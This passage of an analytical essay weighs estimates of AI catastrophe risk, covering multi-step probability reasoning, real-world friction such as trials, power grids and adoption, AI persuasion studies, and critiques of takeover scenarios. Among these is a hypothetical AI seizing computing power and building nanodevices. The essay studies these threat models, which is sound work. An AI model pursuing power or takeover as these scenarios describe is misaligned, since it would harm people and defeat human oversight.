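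The table is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 30% may have the same view of the technology and differ only over whether people could stop a system that had begun to seize power. The table also shows how an estimate should change with events. Someone who accepted all of Carlsmith's numbers and then learned that the first premise was true should raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%, even if nothing else about AI had turned out worse than expected.

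His figure covers one kind of catastrophe, so it leaves out others, such as people deliberately using AI to cause mass deaths. Some of the premises are also stronger than necessary. Companies might carelessly release dangerous systems even if safe ones were only slightly harder to build, so a catastrophe could happen even if the third premise is false. If the remaining steps had a combined chance of 5% in that case, the total would rise by 0.52 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 1.6 percentage points. This correction is small, but every premise that is stronger than necessary calls for a similar one, and they all raise the estimate.

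### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate an event's probability by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. He argues that with enough stages, this method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

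The entry concedes that Trump's victory doesn't prove 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but it criticizes Silver's figures for the later stages. Silver seems to have pictured the weak candidate he saw in August trying to collect delegates in the spring. But a candidate who got that far would have shown that he was much stronger than Silver believed. According to the entry, even forecasters who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to change their view enough for a surprise they are only imagining.

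One of Silver's stages, a fight at the party convention, also turned out to be unnecessary. The fight didn't happen because Trump had already won enough delegates. Silver had counted it as a step on every route to the nomination, though only some routes included it.

People also avoid probabilities near zero or one. Suppose the right probability for an outcome is 90%, and someone divides the path to it into 24 steps. Each step would need a probability of about 99.6%, which sounds arrogant. A cautious person who says 95% for each step ends up with 29%. The entry warns that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they have learned to distrust numbers like 99.6%. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a motive to keep adding steps.

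Yudkowsky called the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommended against ever using it. His especially bad example was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method.

Misuse is a reason to check the inputs, but not to stop breaking scenarios into steps. The chain rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so if the product is too low, at least one probability is too low or at least one step isn't required. Someone who estimates the outcome directly can make the same mistakes, and nobody else can see where. Direct estimates are also the easiest for a vivid story to inflate.

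Carlsmith avoided some of Silver's errors by stating that his probabilities were conditional and by using only six premises. He may still have favored middling numbers, since five of his six figures lie between 40% and 80%.

### Whether ruin or survival needs more steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that Yudkowsky founded, argued in 2022 against the structure of estimates like Carlsmith's, saying that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Researchers have to find out how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend, the organization that builds it has to be run well enough to use it for good, and the rest of the world has to be in a state that allows this to work. In his view, a failure in any one of these leads to ruin.

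Soares uses the same multiplication with the outcomes swapped, so the same objections apply. Suppose survival requires ten conditions, each with an 80% chance. If the conditions are independent, humanity has an 11% chance of survival. But they probably share causes. A society that regulates AI competently is also more likely to fund good research and have well-run laboratories. Suppose society is equally likely to be competent, which gives each condition a 98% chance, or incompetent, which gives each a 62% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of survival rises to 41%.

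Soares anticipated this objection. He wrote that if a single variable could overturn his argument, it would be whether humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He doesn't expect this to happen, so he sees the common cause as a reason for pessimism. His position is coherent, but it rests on a judgement about human institutions, and the number of routes adds little support for it.

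The overall probability also depends heavily on whether people get a second attempt, as they did in Bowen's version of the Oakland case. When AI learned to generate pictures, one training process improved hands, birds, colour and composition together, and developers could release bad pictures, see what was wrong and try again. Someone who expected a program to have to master each of these separately might have argued beforehand that AI would never generate pictures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods for controlling a superintelligence would have to work the first time, because nobody could correct one that had already gone wrong. People who expect gradual progress think that earlier, weaker systems will reveal most of the problems while there is still time to fix them. Which side is right affects the probability of survival far more than a few extra conditions on either list.

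The strength of each cause also matters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual reasons for expecting superhuman AI systems to pursue goals: goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, training may produce it by accident, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. Grace objects that nobody knows how strong these pressures are, or how strongly a system would have to pursue goals before it became dangerous. It would be a mistake to treat a pressure that raises the chance of a dangerous system from 1% to 2% as if it made one inevitable. Optimists can make the same mistake about pressures toward safety. Companies have a commercial interest in AI that does what customers want, but that interest may be too weak a safeguard when a rival is about to release a better product.

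### Avoiding estimates that are too low or too high

The errors in both directions are regular enough that a few habits catch most of them.

- For every step, ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, the step belongs to one route, and the other routes need estimates of their own.
- Estimate the steps in order, and before each one describe the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. A forecaster who had pictured Trump winning the early primaries, and asked what sort of candidate does that, would have been less likely to say 50% for the next stage.
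- Merge two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. If the total changes a lot, the number of steps is affecting the answer, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.
- When there are several routes, look for a step that they all need and estimate it separately. The total can't be higher than the chance of that step.
- Estimate the opposite outcome by the same method. Someone who multiplies six premises and gets a 5% chance of ruin, then multiplies ten conditions and gets an 11% chance of survival, has accounted for only 16% of the possibilities. If ruin and survival are the only two outcomes, one or both of the estimates must be far too low.
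- Repeat the calculation with every input a little higher and a little lower, and report the range. If it runs from 2% to 12%, quoting 5.1% claims more precision than the inputs have.
- Estimate whether the outcome will ever happen separately from whether it will happen by a given date. For the date, find the slowest step that nobody knows how to shorten, and use that to set the earliest plausible time.

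## What stands between an AI capability and its effects

The drug company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. If an AI system had produced the same design in one second and nothing else had changed, people would have got the vaccine about two days earlier. Trials, regulatory review and building up production took the other eleven months.

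In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking of any task how much being smarter would help, and on what timescale. He argues that five things limit what extra intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Some of these limits can loosen over time because an AI could work on the obstacles, for example by developing a test on cells in a dish to replace a slow animal experiment.

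### Facts that only experiments can supply

Doctors used to prescribe hormones to women after menopause partly because women who took them had less heart disease. In the 1990s the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, randomly assigned 16,608 women to take hormones or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the women on hormones were having more breast cancer, heart attacks and strokes. Even more capable researchers would have had to run the trial for years, because these diseases take years to appear.

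This is the kind of case Kelly had in mind when he criticized "thinkism". In his 2008 essay in The Technium, he replied to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding in a few more. The AI then orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later they assemble into a working nanodevice. Asked what would happen the day after such an AI appeared, Kelly answered "not much". He didn't think simulations would make that schedule possible, because someone would have to check a simulated cell against a real one, at the real cell's pace.

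One step of that scenario has since largely happened, though the nanodevice has not followed. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It did so without new experiments, which counts against Kelly's argument, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have the evidence they need but fail to draw the right conclusion from it. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first known flight was in 1783. A better reasoner might therefore learn as much from ten experiments as a worse one does from a thousand. It could also run experiments faster, on a smaller scale or in parallel, as laboratories already do with machines that test 1,536 compounds at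 once.

The hormone trial partly supports this reply. In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and his colleagues reanalysed an older observational study as if it had been a trial, comparing women who started taking hormones with women who didn't. Most of the disagreement with the real trial disappeared, so a better analyst might have expected the result from existing data. But in the 1990s several analyses reached different conclusions, and researchers needed the trial to learn which kind to trust.

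The record of parallel testing is less encouraging. Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists had become able to test far more compounds. One explanation they offered was that companies had relied too heavily on testing compounds in bulk against a single biological target. Such testing is of little use if the target turns out not to matter much in the disease.

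In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of his argument on The Technium, Kelly says that intelligence also needs imagination and perseverance, which humans can supply. This part of his argument is weaker, because software can keep trying as long as someone pays for the electricity, and *Think Twice* counts patience among the advantages an AI would have.

Amodei takes a position between the two. He guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology come ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that 100 years could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. As evidence that talent is scarce, he says that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but needed another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

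Some of that delay was due to missing data, though. Biologists worked out what CRISPR was for partly by matching pieces of it to viral genes. Other laboratories had to sequence those viruses first, so even a cleverer biologist couldn't have made the comparison in 1990.

### Materials, energy and equipment

An AI company that wants to build a large data centre needs electricity, and in the United States new power plants wait years to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from under two years in 2008.

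Part of the delay is paperwork. Grid operators have to study how each new plant would affect the network, and developers file requests for many projects they never build. Better software could speed up the studies, but it would do less for the next stage, in which crews put up power lines and manufacturers work through a backlog of transformer orders.

Companies can sometimes avoid the wait for grid power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, by its own account. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines on the site, and local groups objected to the pollution and the lack of permits for the turbines. An estimate based on the usual construction time and the usual wait for power would have been years too long. But money and a willingness to fight with the neighbours explain most of the speed, and a competitor with a smarter planner but less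 of either might still have had to wait.

Extra intelligence helps most with this kind of step when it changes what the project needs. It may also speed up construction. Amodei suggests that superintelligent physicists might get a collider like the one in Kelly's example built sooner.

### Reliability outside tests

In 2016 researchers at Google reported that an AI system could detect diabetic eye disease in good photographs about as well as specialists. About two years later, nurses in Thailand began using it at 11 clinics. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, partly because many of the rooms were too bright for a clear picture. The nurses had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when they could see nothing wrong.

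Problems like this come to light quickly because they are common. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than a share p of its uses, someone has to observe about

n = 3/p

uses without a single failure. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 uses.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

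By the same calculation, a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the distance in under seven weeks, but a city may not allow that many until it has evidence that they are safe. Companies therefore expand in stages and look at minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure. More intelligence can help by improving the system and simulating dangerous situations, but it helps less with failures that nobody has thought to simulate. After a major software change, it may also be unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

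### Permission and insurance

Moderna applied for emergency authorization on 30 November 2020 and got it 18 days later, so the regulator's decision took up only a small part of the eleven months. Most of the time went on producing the evidence the regulator required, including a trial with 30,000 participants. Half of them got a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough participants to catch the virus. By the first analysis, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group.

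A less effective vaccine would have needed a longer or larger trial. Detecting an effect half as large usually takes about four times as many patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so an AI that designed much better drugs would shorten their trials. This argument works well for treatments with large, quick effects, but it applies less to a drug that slows ageing, since researchers may have to wait decades to see whether people live longer.

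Amodei also thinks regulators could arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. Researchers might have learned sooner whether the vaccines worked by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, as a British team did with unvaccinated ones in 2021. Whether to allow such experiments is society's choice, so AI could shorten this part of the delay only by changing what people are willing to permit.

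Insurers rely on records of past claims, which don't exist for a new technology. In the 1950s American companies were ready to build nuclear power stations, but private insurers would cover each reactor for at most $60 million. Better modelling of accidents might have persuaded the insurers to offer more, but in the end Congress had to intervene. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 promised up to $500 million more from the government and limited what the companies could owe.

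*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Substack, complains that people dismiss court cases, compliance and old computer systems by citing competitive pressure. Competition does push companies to adopt AI, but it doesn't make a court hear a case sooner. However, AI can have many effects without anyone's permission. An employee can start using a chatbot without telling anyone, and a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network doesn't need a licence or insurance. Someone who adds a regulatory delay to every scenario will expect some of the harmful ones later than they could happen.

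### Reorganizing work

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. Factory owners had usually replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many owners waited to make that change until the old building wore out.

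In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way. They count electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model, and a company turns it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early adopters then learn to use it, and finally organizations and laws adapt.

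Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many people to change together. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up tasks that earlier software had already made quick, so the bottleneck remains. In legal disputes, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, leaving neither better off.

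A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. This faster adoption seems to contradict the account above. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used AI rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. The share using them rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically.

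*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that they took off within years. It adds that a survey of individuals leaves out AI that companies build into their own systems. Both sides are partly right, because they measure different stages. The survey shows that access to AI is no longer much of an obstacle, but the figures on working hours show that people's habits were still slow to change in 2024. Neither source shows how long organizations will take to adapt, since that stage had barely begun.

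The critique mainly objects to the choice of precedent. It argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology, and that a technology that can replace human thought may not belong in the same category as electricity. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far the change will eventually go, and someone forecasting the next decade could accept much of both arguments.

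In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expects the effects to take decades. Mounk replied that something on the scale of electricity sounded fairly abnormal to him.

Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, seems to have shifted a little. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. His July 2026 talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, says openly that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improvement. He still denies that anything a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of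 work.

### Whether AI could handle friction itself

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of advanced AI, thinks many arguments about friction assume too weak an AI. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as starting and running a company or learning to operate an unfamiliar robot with a little practice. A critic told him that the physical world is full of small problems that only humans can handle. Byrnes answered that ambitious adults do handle such problems, so a system that couldn't wouldn't be AGI. The critic agreed and admitted to having pictured today's chatbots.

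Byrnes also points out that skilled immigrants find work in a new country without anyone redesigning the economy for them. They learn the local rules, ask for help and start businesses, and an AGI could do the same. This is a strong reply to the story about electric motors. A motor can't rearrange a factory, but a company staffed by AGIs could organize itself around them from the start and compete with firms that hadn't changed.

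The argument is partly true by definition, so the uncertainty shifts to whether and when anyone will build such a system. Byrnes puts the chance that someone will within his lifetime at about 90%. He doesn't think today's language models could run a company for years, and he expects AGI to need a different approach. The argument is also weaker for steps that delay even capable people, such as waiting for the results of a trial.

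Another objection concerns how an AI would become so capable. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet has a vast amount of code, but its material on negotiating or managing a company is mostly commentary. Even with code, practising against automatic tests can mislead. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that an automatic grader had accepted.

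The usual answer is that future systems will learn from far fewer examples, or from simulations. Reed replies that learning efficiently doesn't help if there are no examples, and that nobody can simulate customers whose preferences are unknown until they are offered something to buy. His reply seems too strong, because people also enter new markets with no record of what works there, and some learn fast enough to succeed. But they learn by trying things and seeing how others react, which takes time. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he expects companies to approach it by putting AI to work in one industry after another. If so, slow adoption would also slow the growth of AI's capabilities.

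### Scaling up production

In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover within days, which showed that the drug could work in a patient. But the doctors could not make enough to finish treating him, even though they extracted penicillin from his urine to use again, and he died in March.

American penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,660 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945. Researchers in Illinois found that a by-product of processing maize made the mould far more productive, and they found a better strain on a mouldy melon. Engineers learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes. An AI might have had these ideas sooner, but companies still had to build the tanks. They did so quickly because of the war and the government's promise to help.

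Software mostly skips mass production. A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of users in a day, provided it has enough computer chips to run it. But in scenarios that require robots, medicines or weapons, the time between the first working example and the millionth depends on factories, and often on the factories that make their equipment.

### Bohr and the country-sized factory

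In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr realized that uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, was responsible for most of the fission that physicists had observed. It reacts chemically like the rest of the uranium, so engineers have to separate it using a mass difference of about 1%. Bohr concluded that nobody could make enough for a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory.

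Bohr visited the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the bomb, at the end of 1943. According to the physicist Edward Teller, Bohr said he had been right, because the Americans had turned the country into a factory. Teller published this recollection about two decades later, so Bohr's exact words are uncertain.

Workers started building the first uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943, and by July 1945 the site had produced enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The separation plants cost about $1 billion, roughly half of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. When copper for the electromagnets ran short, the engineers borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury.

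Taken literally, Bohr's estimate was too high. The bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, or roughly one American worker in 400. Part of the difference came from better reasoning. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 at most, when others had been thinking in tonnes. Their figure was too low, but it made a bomb look achievable, even though building one still required enormous plants.

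Bohr had correctly identified the bottleneck. But to conclude in 1939 that there would be no bomb, a listener would also have had to assume that no government would pay for the factory. The United States paid because it was at war, feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and had the money and workers to spare. German officials considered the same problem in 1942, judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and never built separation plants on that scale.

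The Americans found a second route. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which they made in reactors that ran on ordinary uranium. Bohr could not have included plutonium in his estimate, because nobody identified it until 1941.

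## How hard it is to steer a large social system

In 2017 the Republican Party held the White House and both houses of the US Congress, and its leaders had promised for seven years to repeal President Obama's health insurance law. The House of Representatives passed a repeal bill in May. In July the Senate rejected a much weaker version by 51 votes to 49, because three Republicans voted with the Democrats.

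The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. The jobs programme in Oakland had dozens of them. Veto players also make it easier to keep things as they are. A company that wants to avoid a new law on AI has to win over only one veto player, while supporters of the law need them all.

A change that gets past the veto players may still provoke reactions that offset it. In 1994 San Francisco voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that tenants in those buildings became more likely to stay in their homes, as the voters had intended. But landlords sold apartments to owner-occupiers or redeveloped the buildings, which cut the supply of rental housing in them by 15%. The economists estimated that this raised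 rents across the city by about 5%. A trader whose AI finds an underpriced share faces a similar reaction from the market, because buying the share pushes up its price and attracts imitators.

The people who carry out a policy can also weaken it. Tessa Bold and her colleagues ran an experiment in Kenya in which randomly chosen schools got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Test scores rose where an international charity ran the scheme, but not where the government ran it with identical contracts. The researchers attributed the gap to delays and to opposition from officials and politicians, because differences between the teachers explained little of it.

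### Disrupting is easier than steering

Steering a system means bringing it to a chosen state, which takes more than disrupting its present one. In May 2021 a criminal group used a single stolen password to break into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across several states. The group wanted a ransom and said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause problems for society.

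Governments can disrupt other countries much more easily than they can steer them. In 2003 American and allied troops took three weeks to reach Baghdad and bring down Saddam Hussein's government. The United States then spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars trying to turn Iraq into a stable democracy, but an insurgency and a civil war followed.

Disrupting a large social system is easier than steering it, partly because steering can require many steps to all succeed. Even if the Oakland programme's agreements had been bundled into ten packages, each with an independent 90% chance of being reached, the programme would have had only about a 35% chance of success. If a system stops working when any one of its ten parts fails, an attacker with an independent 10% chance of breaking each part has about a 65% chance of stopping it. A disruptor also doesn't need anyone's consent and doesn't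 have to keep the system in its new state.

Disruption is often temporary, though. Colonial's pipeline was running again within a week, and engineers can add spare parts so that one failure doesn't stop everything. An AI scenario that ends in a week-long power cut therefore needs far fewer steps than one that ends with an AI governing a country, and showing that the second is far-fetched is only weak evidence against the first.

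### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

Many governments have "nudge units", teams that try to change people's behaviour with small adjustments such as a clearer letter or a well-timed reminder. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared 26 nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering about 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

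Effects in the government trials were about five-sixths smaller than those in the journals, but DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication accounts for about 70% of the difference. Journals tend to publish trials with impressive results, and small trials produce such results by chance more often than large ones. Many of the published effects were therefore probably never as large as they looked, and most of the gap does not come from trying the method on a large population. Some of the rest reflects differences in what the two groups tried.

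The smaller effect can still be worth having. If a letter to a million people raises the share who claim a benefit by 1.4 points, 14,000 more people get it. But a forecast based on the journals' figure would be 87,000.

Even a successful trial may not change what an organization does. DellaVigna, Linos and Woojin Kim followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials with a nudge unit, and found that the cities later used the tested message in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which messages they kept. A better predictor was whether the message revised a letter the city already sent, which made adoption more likely. An AI that found the best possible letter would face the same problem if the city had to start a new mailing to use it.

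### Persuading voters

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American elections, nine of which they ran themselves. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly chooses some voters to visit, phone or write to, and researchers later compare which candidates they chose with the choices of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero.

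They found some exceptions. Contact could change votes in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party. It sometimes worked in a general election when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact early in a campaign also had an effect when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect faded before election day. The finding concerns which candidate people choose, and campaigns can still gain by getting their supporters to vote.

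All of this predates AI systems that can hold a long conversation with each voter. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations are especially informative because giving money costs the giver something, unlike changing a survey answer.

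The study did not measure votes in an election. A donor can decide on the spot, while a voter who changes their mind in September will hear from friends, newspapers and the other side before voting in November. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its AI. The results show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people once a conversation has begun.

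The main limit on using chatbots to persuade voters may be getting people to start talking to them. In 2025 Kalla and colleagues reported experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to use it, against about $100 by conventional methods. They judged, however, that campaigns could scale up the conventional methods much more easily. More persuasive AI would lower the cost per voter, but it wouldn't make people more willing to start a conversation.

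### An estimate for one election

Suppose an election has 10 million voters and two candidates. An AI campaign reaches a fifth of the voters, 2% of those switch to the candidate it supports, and half of the switches last until election day. These inputs are only illustrative. The number of votes that change is

10,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 20,000.

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. If the rival then runs a similar campaign and wins back 15,000 voters, the remaining gain is 5,000 voters, which changes the margin by 0.1 points.

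Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the input we know least about matters most. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | First estimate | Possible range | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 20% | 5% to 60% | 0.1 to 1.2 points |
| Share of those who switch | 2% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.02 to 2 points |
| Share of switches that last | 50% | 25% to 100% | 0.2 to 0.8 points |

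The share who switch has by far the widest range. Its lower end is close to what Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigns, and its upper end would require AI to be far more persuasive in a general election than any method they studied. The share that lasts matters least, since it can't more than double. In an earlier study of political conversations with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of the change in people's attitudes remained after a month.

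The inputs may also depend on each other. A campaign that triples its reach to 60% will probably have to reach people who are harder to persuade. If only 0.5% of the additional voters switch, the margin changes by 0.6 points instead of 1.2.

A change of 0.4 points affects the result only if the other candidate would otherwise have won by less than that. Some elections are that close, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A small push can therefore decide who governs a country, but nobody can be sure beforehand which elections will be close enough. Whoever arranged the victory would still have to get the winner's policies through the Senate.

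### Stories in which only the AI acts

Many AI scenarios leave out the rival's response. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares them to *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing. The film shows about six people designing, building and running the machine that breaks Germany's wartime codes, when in fact thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and hundreds more built the machines. Lee thinks AI takeover scenarios also have too few characters, and in particular only one powerful AI.

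He expects there to be many AIs. The world has far more computing power than a single copy of a model can use efficiently, so a company that wants to earn money from a new model will run many copies for different customers. A person playing chess against the best software will lose, but the match is much fairer if she has equally good software. Similarly, someone who suspected a chatbot of trying to take over the world could ask another AI how to stop it.

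This is a good reason to reject scenarios in which nobody responds to the villain. It is less reassuring about disruption, because attackers can have an advantage even when both sides have the same tools. A hospital, for example, has to block every attempt to break in, since one success is enough for the attackers. The copies may also share a fault, like the model that reads scans for 20 hospitals, and then asking a second copy for help gives no protection.

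Lee argued that people can leave short-term choices to an AI and keep the big ones for themselves, much as the passenger in a driverless car picks the destination. He expects a very capable AI to be able to explain its advice, as Turing explained his methods to colleagues. One of his readers objected that companies and armies that let AI make decisions will beat those that wait for human approval, and that people who can't check the AI's explanation will have to follow its advice anyway or fall behind. Lee's division of labour is feasible, but whether it lasts depends on how much an organization loses by waiting for approval, which will differ between a hospital and an air force.

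Adam Elkus makes a related argument about human beings in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the word "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who applied it to war. Elkus complains that only the humans encounter friction in scenarios of AI takeover. The AI needs people to act for it, yet they always do what it wants.

Elkus's main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a few close advisers and depended on his intelligence services to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. Informants told officers what they wanted to hear, officers did the same with their superiors, and Putin went to war with badly mistaken beliefs. Elkus adds that people also cheat the machines that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

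Putin's invasion of Ukraine shows the difference between steering a society and disrupting it more than it shows the weakness of planners. Friction kept him from putting a friendly government in Kyiv, but the invasion still did enormous harm, driving millions of people from their homes.

Elkus also cites the failure of American health authorities to get people to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but he exaggerates that failure. In an August 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of American adults said they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time in the past month. Laws and shop rules had helped, so many institutions pushing in roughly the same direction had steered the public successfully. Elkus concedes that his objections don't decisively refute takeover scenarios.

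### Whether anyone can plan far ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman gave a more general reason to doubt that a very intelligent AI could outmanoeuvre everyone else. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for long, elaborate plans to work. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until both do no better than the seasonal average. If societies are similar, greater intelligence will help a lot with tasks such as engineering and hacking, but much less with choosing a strategy for the next decade.

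Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They don't expect the all-AI company to win easily, because it is better only at the part of the job where greater skill matters least. They think the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans who have powerful AI tools for short tasks.

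Barak and Edelman argue that if long-range decisions needed exceptional reasoning, companies would choose their leaders from among the highest scorers on tests of it. As evidence, they cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for men who became doctors.

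Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that almost nothing follows from these scores, because chief executives are still well above average, they need abilities and experience that the tests don't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Edelman, writing as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the article, and that the argument as a whole should lower some people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe without ruling it out.

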